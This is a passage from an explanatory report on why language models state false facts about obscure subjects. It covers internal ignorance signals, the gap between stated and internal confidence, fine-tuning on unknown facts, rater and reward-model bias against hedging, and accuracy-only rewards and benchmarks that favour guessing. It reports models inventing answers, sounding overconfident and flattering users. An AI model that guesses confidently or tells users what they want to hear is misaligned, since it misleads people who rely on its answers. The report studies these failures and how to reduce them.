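In one test that failed, switching on the "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Most effects also required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter.

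The circuit also misfires. The model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it answered that it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known" features, which blocked the refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model refused.

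The signal in these examples reflects whether a name is familiar, not whether the model can recall the particular fact. Many rare facts, such as Kalai's birthday, are about people whose names are fairly familiar. A similar error could explain DeepSeek's answers, although nobody has traced how the model produced them.

### Known and unknown names in smaller models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, in *Do I Know This Entity?* They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features responded almost only to unknown names, across all four categories. One responded to "20 Angry Men" but not to the real film *12 Angry Men*.

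They then asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names while strengthening its "unknown" feature, and the model refused to answer nearly all of them. When they removed the feature's influence, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

The researchers had found these features in the base model, before any training to refuse. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a signal of ignorance by itself, and post-training can connect that signal to a refusal. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* supports this with a 318-million-parameter model that had no post-training. The model's internal signal grew stronger throughout training, but its output never expressed doubt.

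The signal doesn't affect every kind of reply. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, the model leaned towards "yes".

A separate feature helped predict errors on questions that a Gemma chatbot did answer, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature activates on phrases about missing information, such as a statement in a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

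### Does the signal weaken for rare subjects?

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* provides the best evidence, which suggests that errors about obscure subjects are easier to detect. The paper tests whether an error drew on associations with the subject by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's prediction changes. A large change means that the answer depended on the name. "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" is an associated error, because Obama's name often appears near the word "Chicago".

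They then tested how well several signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B: internal state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA-3-8B: probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B: internal state | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B: probability of the answer | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Almost all of LLaMA's errors about the least popular subjects were unassociated, so the signals work where ignorance is most common. When the model makes an unassociated error, it spreads its probability over many possible answers. An associated error comes from the same internal process as a correct memory, and the model's internal states are much the same in both cases.

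The two kinds of error also differed in how well LLaMA learned to refuse the questions that caused them. After fine-tuning on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly. After fine-tuning on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* covers only two models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only short factual statements.

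Two other studies find that models are more uncertain about rare subjects. In *TailNLG* (2026), models predicted text about obscure subjects less well than text about famous ones, though unusual names may cause some of that difference. *SpanUQ* (2026) trained an estimator to judge from Qwen3-14B's internal state how uncertain the model is about each part of a biography. The estimator worked almost as well for obscure people (AUROC 0.937) as for well-known ones (0.953). However, the test set had the same mix of certain and uncertain passages for both groups, which is easier than real use, where passages about obscure people are uncertain far more often.

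Uncertainty signals that researchers haven't trained for the purpose do worse in long answers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that for many models, these signals had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7 at distinguishing right from wrong individual facts. They worked better on whole lines of text.

### A good signal when almost every answer is wrong

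Even a good detector lets through many wrong answers when few answers are right. Suppose it accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.93 allows. LLaMA got only about 5 in 100 answers right for the least popular subjects. The detector would accept 4 of those 5, along with 9 or 10 of the 95 wrong answers. The user would see far fewer wrong answers, but about 70% of the answers shown would still be wrong.

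Jiang and colleagues show what a perfect signal could achieve. They gave models the symptoms of 2,000 real patients and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. If *p* is the share of cases in which the first diagnosis is right, and *c* is the share of cases the system answers, then

accuracy among answered cases ≤ *p* / *c*

and it can never exceed 100%. Eight small open models got at most 4.6% right on ultra-rare diseases, those that affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000. Out of 1,000 such patients, that is 46 right answers. A system that answers for 100 of the patients can't be right more than 46% of the time, however well it chooses them. To avoid every error, it would have to answer for only 46 patients and abstain on the other 954.

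The models' own confidence fell well short of this limit. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's confidence separated its right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, but of the 16% of cases it was most confident about, it got 16% right. Llama 3.1 8B gave its top confidence rating in 92% of cases and got 5% of those right.

Better models ease the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with extended reasoning, got 22.4% of ultra-rare cases right, so the formula no longer rules out perfect accuracy on a tenth of them. The study defines rarity by the number of patients, which is only a rough guide to how much text exists about a disease.

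### Does stated confidence match the internal signal?

Most users can't see a model's probabilities or internal state. They can only ask how sure the model is, and the reply often has little to do with either.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 open models to rate their answers from 0 to 10 and, on eight multiple-choice tasks, compared each rating with the probability the model gave its chosen option. The average correlation across questions was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the two rise and fall together perfectly.

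One cause is that the ratings bunch together. If a model rates almost every answer 8 or 10, the ratings can't reflect differences between questions. Post-trained models were also more overconfident than base models, with an average gap between ratings and accuracy of 29 percentage points, compared with 19. Adding praise or criticism to the prompt could raise the ratings without bringing them closer to the internal probabilities. Those probabilities are an imperfect standard because they can also be miscalibrated.

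Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied where the two kinds of confidence come from in three model families with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded a model's activity as it read a question that didn't mention confidence. A linear formula applied to this activity predicted how often the model would answer correctly over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

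A second formula predicted the confidence the model would state. The two formulas relied on almost unrelated directions in the model's activity, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical. The two signals may still not be independent, because different directions can carry overlapping information. But Miao and Ungar could also change stated confidence on its own. On trivia questions, pushing Mistral 7B's activity along the confidence direction raised its average stated confidence from 56% to 94%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 34%.

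Asking for an answer and a confidence rating together made things worse, because the directions for confidence and accuracy then pointed opposite ways. Miao and Ungar had more success with a system that reads the internal accuracy signal and then adjusts the stated confidence to match, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. This is strong evidence that the models had usable information that their stated confidence did not reflect. Miao and Ungar tested questions on maths, trivia and general knowledge but did not report separate results for rare subjects.

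Most evidence about the largest models comes from what they write. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes tests of seven frontier models, all of which failed a validity check on their stated confidence. It also cites internal detectors that reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) leaves open the possibility that a model decides whether to answer on better grounds than its stated confidence suggests.

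### Knowledge, signal or use?

A model that lacks knowledge can still avoid giving a wrong answer. Small open models have a fairly strong internal signal of their ignorance about very obscure subjects, yet their replies often don't reflect it. For these subjects, the fault seems to lie mainly in how models use the signal. In Smith and colleagues' test of scholarly references, only one of the 912 requests led to a refusal, although the prompt forbade commentary, which discouraged models from admitting ignorance.

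The model's internal signal is often wrong when the name is familiar but the fact isn't. The Karpathy error and the poor detection of associated errors both fit this pattern. A model that acted perfectly on the signal would still make many of these mistakes.

Newer commercial models can make some use of whatever signal they have of their own ignorance. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results, GPT-5-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini and was right on 43% of the questions it attempted, compared with 21% for o4-mini. Abstaining at random would not have raised that share, but because these are different models, abstention may not explain the whole difference.

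## How do fine-tuning and human preferences teach a model to assert?

Post-training can teach a model to give a reply such as "I don't know" when its internal signals indicate ignorance, but it can also teach the model to answer anyway. A model trained on example answers containing facts it never learned can learn to state things it can't recall. It can also learn to leave out doubt when developers reward it for answers that people like, because people tend to give lower ratings to answers that express doubt.

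### Imitating answers the model couldn't have given

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect questions with good answers, written by people or by another model, and train the base model to reproduce the answers. Suppose one example asks for Adam Kalai's birthday and gives the correct date. If the base model can recall the date, the example teaches it to state what it recalls. If it can't, the example mainly teaches it to answer questions about birthdays with a date, whether or not the date is right. So whether a correct answer is good training depends on what the model can already recall.

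Replacing the date with "I don't know" would teach a model that can recall the date to withhold it. To choose between the two answers, the people who write the examples would need to know what the model can recall, and they usually don't.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in 2023. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) lists him among several researchers who had suggested it. It also lists Leo Gao, whose 2021 post made a similar point about imitating people who know more than the model.

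To test the idea, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on factual questions generated from Wikidata, a public database. They first asked the base model each question 170 times with varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. One unknown fact was that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County. The base model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas.

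The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that stage, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to the model's accuracy on new questions. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything in the set, and its accuracy on new questions had usually dropped.

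| Training set | All test questions: best point → 50 passes | Questions the base model reliably got right: best point → 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Only facts the base model got right with some prompts | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Natural mix, 36% unknown | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% |
| Only unknown facts | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

The model trained only on unknown facts failed nearly half of the questions that the base model had reliably answered. None of those questions were in the training set, so the training had not simply replaced the old answers with new ones.

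A simple formula fits the results of all the mixtures well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* and *U* are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points. Measured accuracy for this mixture fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question that were missing from the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming an organisation's founder.

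This supports Schulman's argument only in part. The fine-tuned model answered every question, so the experiment couldn't show whether it had become less likely to abstain. The model did begin to give wrong answers about facts it could previously recall, but something other than a learned habit of inventing could have caused this. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes later evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned about Hubbard County might then mention it when answering other questions.

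### Copying the form of an answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested the habit more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They reasoned that when a model can't recall the answer to a training question, it can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. They expected it to then give that kind of answer whenever a question is unfamiliar.

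Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In the first model's training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second's, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards an even spread over all four letters, and the second moved towards an even split between B and C.

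The same thing happened with trivia questions that had no options to choose from. Kang and colleagues compared three training sets:

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, it increasingly replied "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers, but no link to familiarity, it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

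So adding examples of abstention doesn't help much by itself. The examples have to match the questions that this particular model can't answer.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried this with the fine-tuning set in which half the questions were unknown to the model, replacing the answers to those questions with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong before the change. Training past that point also stopped reducing the accuracy of the answers it gave.

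Rare subjects are a particular risk because a correct example answer about one is more likely to contain facts the model doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ghosal and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on well-known facts were more accurate than models fine-tuned on obscure ones. A developer who adds many expert-written answers about obscure topics to fill gaps in the model's knowledge could therefore make it less reliable.

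Both of the main experiments used a single older model and short questions, and developers have had time to change their methods since. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta chose the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, to fit what the models had learned in pretraining. Most companies don't publish their fine-tuning data, so outsiders can't tell how much this kind of imitation still contributes to chatbots' errors.

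### Turning choices into a reward

After supervised fine-tuning, developers often train on human preferences. People called raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. For each pair, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual training loss as

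loss = −log σ(*R*(chosen) − *R*(rejected))

where *R* is the score and σ is again the logistic function. If the chosen answer scores 2 points more than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points less, the loss is 2.13. Training changes the scores to make the average loss as small as possible.

When raters disagree, the loss is smallest if σ of the score difference equals the share *q* of raters who chose the first answer. The score difference is then ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)), which is 0 for an even split and about 2 for a split of 88% to 12%.

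The assistant then writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs. With either method, the assistant learns what raters would probably choose, and it learns what is true only as far as their choices reflect the truth.

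### Why a slight preference is enough

Suppose a prompt asks for an obscure researcher's birthday. One answer gives a date and the other is "I don't know". The raters can't find the birthday, so they choose by how helpful each answer seems, and 55% choose the date. The reward model then scores the date higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.

An assistant trained only to maximise its score would give a date every time, even though 45% of the raters preferred the abstention. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. The best compromise between score and penalty multiplies the odds of giving a date by e^(0.20/β), where β is the penalty's strength. If the model gave a date half the time before this training, a β of 0.1 raises the odds from 1:1 to about 7.4:1, so the model gives a date 88% of the time. With a β of 0.05, it gives one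 98% of the time.

The result changes if raters check the dates. If they catch a share *k* of the false ones and always choose the abstention when they do, they prefer the date in about (1 − *k*) × 55% of the comparisons, because almost every invented birthday is false. Abstaining earns the higher score when this is below 50%, which requires *k* to be above about 9%.

| Raters who choose the date when they can't check it | False dates they must catch before abstaining pays |
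|---|---|
| 52% | 4% |
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% |

Raters would catch nearly every false answer about the capital of France, so a small preference for confident answers does no harm there. But they may catch almost no false answers about a private person's birthday or a subsection of a state law. The same preference can therefore teach a model to guess on rare subjects while leaving it accurate on common ones.

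The reward model also has gaps in its knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. The models learned to score unfamiliar answers as correct, including false ones, when all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were true, and as incorrect when those were all false. If raters accepted most claims about obscure subjects, a reward model would probably learn to accept them too.

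### Do raters dislike doubt?

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined four collections of paired answers that developers had used to train an open reward model. The researchers looked for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", and of doubt, such as "I think". In direct comparisons, hedged text won 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text expressing certainty. Plain text won between 52% and 55% of its comparisons with hedged text, depending on how the researchers calculated the 9%. This range is close to the invented example.

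The raters seem mainly to have disliked doubt. They didn't favour emphatic certainty, because plain text also beat text with phrases like "I'm certain". But they may not have been reacting to the doubt itself, because the paired texts differed in other ways. Writers who hedge may know less, so some hedged answers may have lost because they were worse. At least one of the four collections was partly synthetic, so some of its choices may not have come from people.

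People tend to treat a plainly stated answer as certain. In another experiment in the same paper, 25 people saw trivia questions about capital cities and the first words of a chatbot's reply, and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on replies that expressed certainty nearly 90% of the time, and on plain ones almost as often. When the reply began by expressing doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. DeepSeek's bare "15-06" would probably have seemed just as reliable as a reply that began with "I'm sure".

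People can learn to use a chatbot's expressions of doubt if they are accurate. Another group played 50 rounds with feedback, and the chatbot sounded sure only when it was right. After about 20 rounds, players relied on the confident answers 99% of the time and on the doubtful ones about 1% of the time. For a different group, the chatbot gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and then behaved perfectly. They made the right choice in only 86% of the later rounds. The figure was 98% for a group whose chatbot's early mistakes were correct answers that sounded doubtful. Early overconfidence therefore harmed players' later choices more than early excessive doubt did, although each group had only 25 people.

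More recent studies show that a chatbot's manner can also affect trust. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even when it is "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that a warm tone made users more likely to agree with wrong answers. Their participants had fact-checking tools, but some never used them. Warmth isn't the same as confidence, so these studies don't replicate the finding about hedging, but they suggest that raters who judge quickly could reward a false answer for its style.

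Raters also like answers that agree with them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites this preference as a cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues documented sycophancy in five deployed assistants. If a user suggests a wrong birthday for an obscure researcher, agreeing may earn the model more reward than admitting ignorance, particularly if the rater also believes the date.

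### Reward models exaggerate the preference

The reward model trained on those four collections penalized expressions of doubt far more than the raters did. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested it on questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's". These openings named no capital, so the scores couldn't depend on whether the answer was true. Plain openings averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86.

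The reward model scores plain openings 5.89 points higher than doubtful ones. Under the loss given above, that gap implies that raters would choose the plain answer 99.7% of the time, but in the data they chose it at most about 55% of the time. Part of this mismatch may arise because the reward model was rarely trained on openings alone, and complete answers might show a smaller gap.

Other reward models have similar problems. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases in widely used reward models to patterns in their training data and concludes that standard preference training can magnify subtle patterns into misplaced preferences.

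Leng and colleagues took a standard set of better and worse answers and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of an answer differed only in that score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, for better and worse answers alike. When the worse answer had a high score and the better answer a low one, the reward models favored the worse answer much more often than before the scores were added.

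This is stronger evidence of a bias than the scores for opening words, because the copies were complete answers that differed only in the number. But Leng and colleagues note that few preference datasets contain numerical confidence ratings. The reward models may have had little training on them, so the result doesn't prove that raters would also prefer the higher number.

The bias is still present in more recent tests. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the accuracy of reward models fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty. Accuracy here means picking out the correct answer, so a reward model with this bias can favour a confident false answer over a correct one that expresses uncertainty. The paper's debiasing method significantly reduced the bias in every model tested, so it isn't a fixed feature of reward models.

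### What happens to the assistant

Assistants change in the direction we would expect from these biases. *Relying on the Unreliable* compared models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families at different stages of training. The base models used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, as did a GPT-3 model that had only supervised fine-tuning. Models trained on human preferences used more expressions of certainty than of doubt.

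Leng and colleagues asked two models, each before and after preference training, to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on multiple-choice questions. The ratings were fairly spread out before preference training, but most were near the top of the scale afterwards. One model was trained with PPO and the other with DPO, which has no separate reward model, so the effect doesn't depend on having one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared 30 open models in 2026 and also found more overconfidence after post-training, though post-training includes more than training on human preferences.

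The best-known example is GPT-4. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse in post-training. One possible reason, mentioned by Leng and colleagues, is that preference training sharpens a model's probabilities. Suppose a base model gives its preferred option a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time. If training raises the probability to 90% without changing which option the model prefers, accuracy stays at 60% and the model becomes overconfident by 30 percentage points.

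The GPT-4 result concerns internal probabilities, which most users never see, while the other results concern wording and stated ratings. These results support the claim that preference training makes assistants sound more certain. But a model can sound surer without making more mistakes, and none of these experiments counted the same model's false answers about rare subjects before and after preference training. It is plausible that preference training also makes assistants invent more facts about rare subjects, but that claim rests more on the reasoning about what raters can check.

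### When preference training reduces falsehoods

Preference training can also make answers more accurate. In Leng and colleagues' main experiments on six sets of questions, standard PPO generally raised accuracy but worsened calibration. Raters and reward models can often identify the better answer to a maths or science question, so training can reduce errors in these subjects while making the remaining errors sound more certain.

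Preference training doesn't always stop a model from abstaining either. The GPT-4 model in *Head-to-Tail* had been trained this way, but when told it could reply "unsure", it declined more questions as the subjects became more obscure. Preference training may therefore do more harm to how a model words its answers by default than to its ability to abstain when asked.

A further experiment by Kang and colleagues shows how much depends on the reward for abstaining. They used PPO to train models on questions with known answers, so no raters were involved. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In one version, abstaining also lost 3 points, and in the other it scored 0. For a random guess among four options, the average reward is

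0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

When the model can't recall an answer, guessing is better than abstaining if abstaining loses 3 points, as in the first version, but worse if abstaining scores 0, as in the second. As questions became less familiar, the first model guessed more and the second abstained more. Both were trained with the same algorithm, so whether reinforcement learning favours assertion depends on which reply scores higher when the model can't recall the answer.

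For human raters, that depends mainly on how many false answers they catch. A rater who compares two summaries with the original text can find an invented detail in a minute or two, so preference training should discourage such inventions. But a rater judging answers about an obscure person may have nothing to check them against. Help from another language model may not fix this. Müller and colleagues cite research by Si and colleagues (2024), who found that such help made people better at checking claims when the model was right but worse when it was convincingly wrong. Raters most need help with rare subjects, where models are wrong most often.

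Developers can avoid these problems by automatically scoring answers against a list of correct ones, but the model will still learn to guess if declining to answer scores no higher than a wrong answer.

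## Why do tests scored on accuracy reward guessing?

Most well-known tests of language models use binary grading. A correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Abstaining always scores 0, so any answer with a chance of being right does better, however small the chance.

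Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, even if the test-taker has no particular answer in mind. Some answer must be correct, so the probabilities of all the possible answers add up to at least 1. If the list of answers is finite, at least one has a probability above 0, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. For a birthday, at least one of the 365 dates must have a probability of 1/365 or more.

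The accuracy gained by guessing can be tiny compared with the harm. A model that guesses 1,000 birthdays at random gets about 3 right and 997 wrong. Its accuracy is 0.3 percentage points higher than if it had replied "I don't know" every time, because the 997 false answers lower its score no more than "I don't know" would.

The proof identifies the strategy that scores best on a test, but it doesn't show that models follow it. Models can learn to follow it if developers also use the test score as a training reward.

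### What happens when accuracy is the reward

One common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of replies to the same question, and the algorithm compares each reply's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and replies with a negative advantage less probable.

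Suppose a model abstains half the time when asked for an obscure researcher's birthday, and when it does give a date, the date is right 5% of the time. In about 82% of groups of eight replies, no reply is right. Every reward is then 0, so nothing stands out from the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The other 18% of groups contain at least one right answer, as in this example:

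| Reply | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 1 | 1 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| Wrong date | 3 | 0 | −0.38 | −1.13 |
| "I don't know" | 4 | 0 | −0.38 | −1.51 |

Each wrong date has the same negative advantage as each abstention. But to give any date, right or wrong, the model must first begin an answer instead of an abstention. The advantages of the four replies that gave a date add up to 2.65 − 1.13, or about +1.51, and those of the abstentions add up to −1.51. The update therefore makes the model more likely to answer this question, although 19 out of 20 of its answers are wrong.

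An abstention scores 0 and no reply can score lower, so an abstention can never have a positive advantage. Training on a group of replies therefore either makes the model less likely to abstain or has no effect on how often it abstains.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a formula for the average push in a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For a group of *n* replies, it is

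(*n* − 1) × *h* × (1 − *h*) × (expected reward for answering − expected reward for abstaining)

where *h* is the probability that the model answers. In the birthday example, this is 7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05, or about 0.09 in favour of answering. A question whose answer the model gets right 90% of the time would give a push 18 times as strong. Training on one question also changes how the model responds to others, so a model may learn the habit of answering mainly from questions it knows well and then apply it to obscure ones.

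To test the effect of this reward, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026, *KARL*) trained two small open models on 19,200 factual questions, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The table shows their results on new questions from the same collection.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
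| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |

Both models became more accurate and stopped abstaining. Llama had rarely abstained before, so its gain in accuracy meant fewer wrong answers overall. Qwen gave many more wrong answers, because most of its former abstentions turned into errors. Neither model abstained on the trivia or biomedical question sets either, although the training included no questions from those sets.

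In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with the same two models and four sets of questions. Abstentions fell from around 15% to less than 1%. Wrong answers rose from 61.4% to 70.6% for Qwen and from 53.1% to 63.3% for Llama.

Once a model has stopped abstaining, rewarding abstention may not bring it back. In one of the *KARL* experiments, Llama was trained first on accuracy alone, then with a reward for abstaining when it couldn't answer. After the first stage, it no longer produced any abstentions for the algorithm to reward, so it never started abstaining again.

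The model may still have the information it needs to give a better response. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models to judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules, with a reward that always gave some credit for saying it does. In some runs, the models ended up saying this almost every time. But in one version of the task, a simple detector fitted to the model's internal activity before this training could still separate the conclusions that followed from those that didn't.

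### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Together these use ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | None |
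| Omni-MATH | Olympiad maths | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Competition maths | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 difficult tasks, many on reasoning | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing faults in software | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from dozens of fields | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | Some |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. It uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Under the grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly made-up answer.

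Multiple-choice tests make guessing particularly worthwhile, because a blind guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average. When a language model grades the answers, it sometimes marks wrong ones as correct, so even a wrong guess can earn points.

The survey covers only ten of the most prominent tests. HELM contains hundreds of others, including a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. Most of the ten measure reasoning or practical skills rather than recall of obscure facts, so they could encourage false answers about rare subjects only if a habit of always answering carries over from one kind of task to another.

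Developers use these tests to present their models. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Stanford's 2025 AI Index reported results for six of the ten, and noted that hallucination benchmarks had not been widely adopted.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

A benchmark can record abstentions and still reward guessing if people quote only its accuracy. SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), counts correct, incorrect and unattempted questions separately. The paper's ideal is a model that gets as many questions right as possible without attempting those it isn't confident about. But developers often use accuracy as the headline figure.

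o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini by that measure, with 20.6% against 16.0%, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Earlier figures from OpenAI, which Kalai and colleagues published in September 2025, show the same pattern. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong.

Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess if unsure. With this instruction, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, which reversed their earlier order. GPT-5-mini's lower score before had come from abstaining rather than knowing less.

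The second run also suggests that GPT-5-mini had mostly withheld answers that were likely to be wrong. With the new instruction, it abstained on 1.5% of questions, down from 63.2%. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed about the same, only 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave in the first run.

### How large should the penalty be?

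A test can discourage guessing by taking away points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. An answer with a probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero when *p* is greater than

*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

which is the confidence threshold. A test designer who wants a certain threshold can turn the formula round to find the penalty, *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

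| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

(The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 gives a threshold of 67%.)

Even a very small penalty for wrong answers makes a random guess score worse, on average, than not answering. For a birthday guess with a 1/365 chance of being right, any penalty above 1/364 of a point is enough. For an answer with a 5% chance, the penalty must exceed about 0.05 points. Larger penalties are needed to discourage answers with a moderate chance of being right, such as a half-remembered date.

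Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalising errors. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, answering again scores higher on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Neither method is new. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970, and exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalised wrong answers.

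The formula shows when answering is better than abstaining, but the model still has to estimate its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about an equivalent scoring rule. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right only half the time will lose points under a penalty of 3, even if it follows the rule exactly.

### An experiment with the scoring stated in the question

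Students usually know how an exam treats wrong answers, but language models rarely have this information. Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, which states the scoring in the question itself. They used SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to test how an open rubric affects the case for adopting a simple method of reducing hallucinations.

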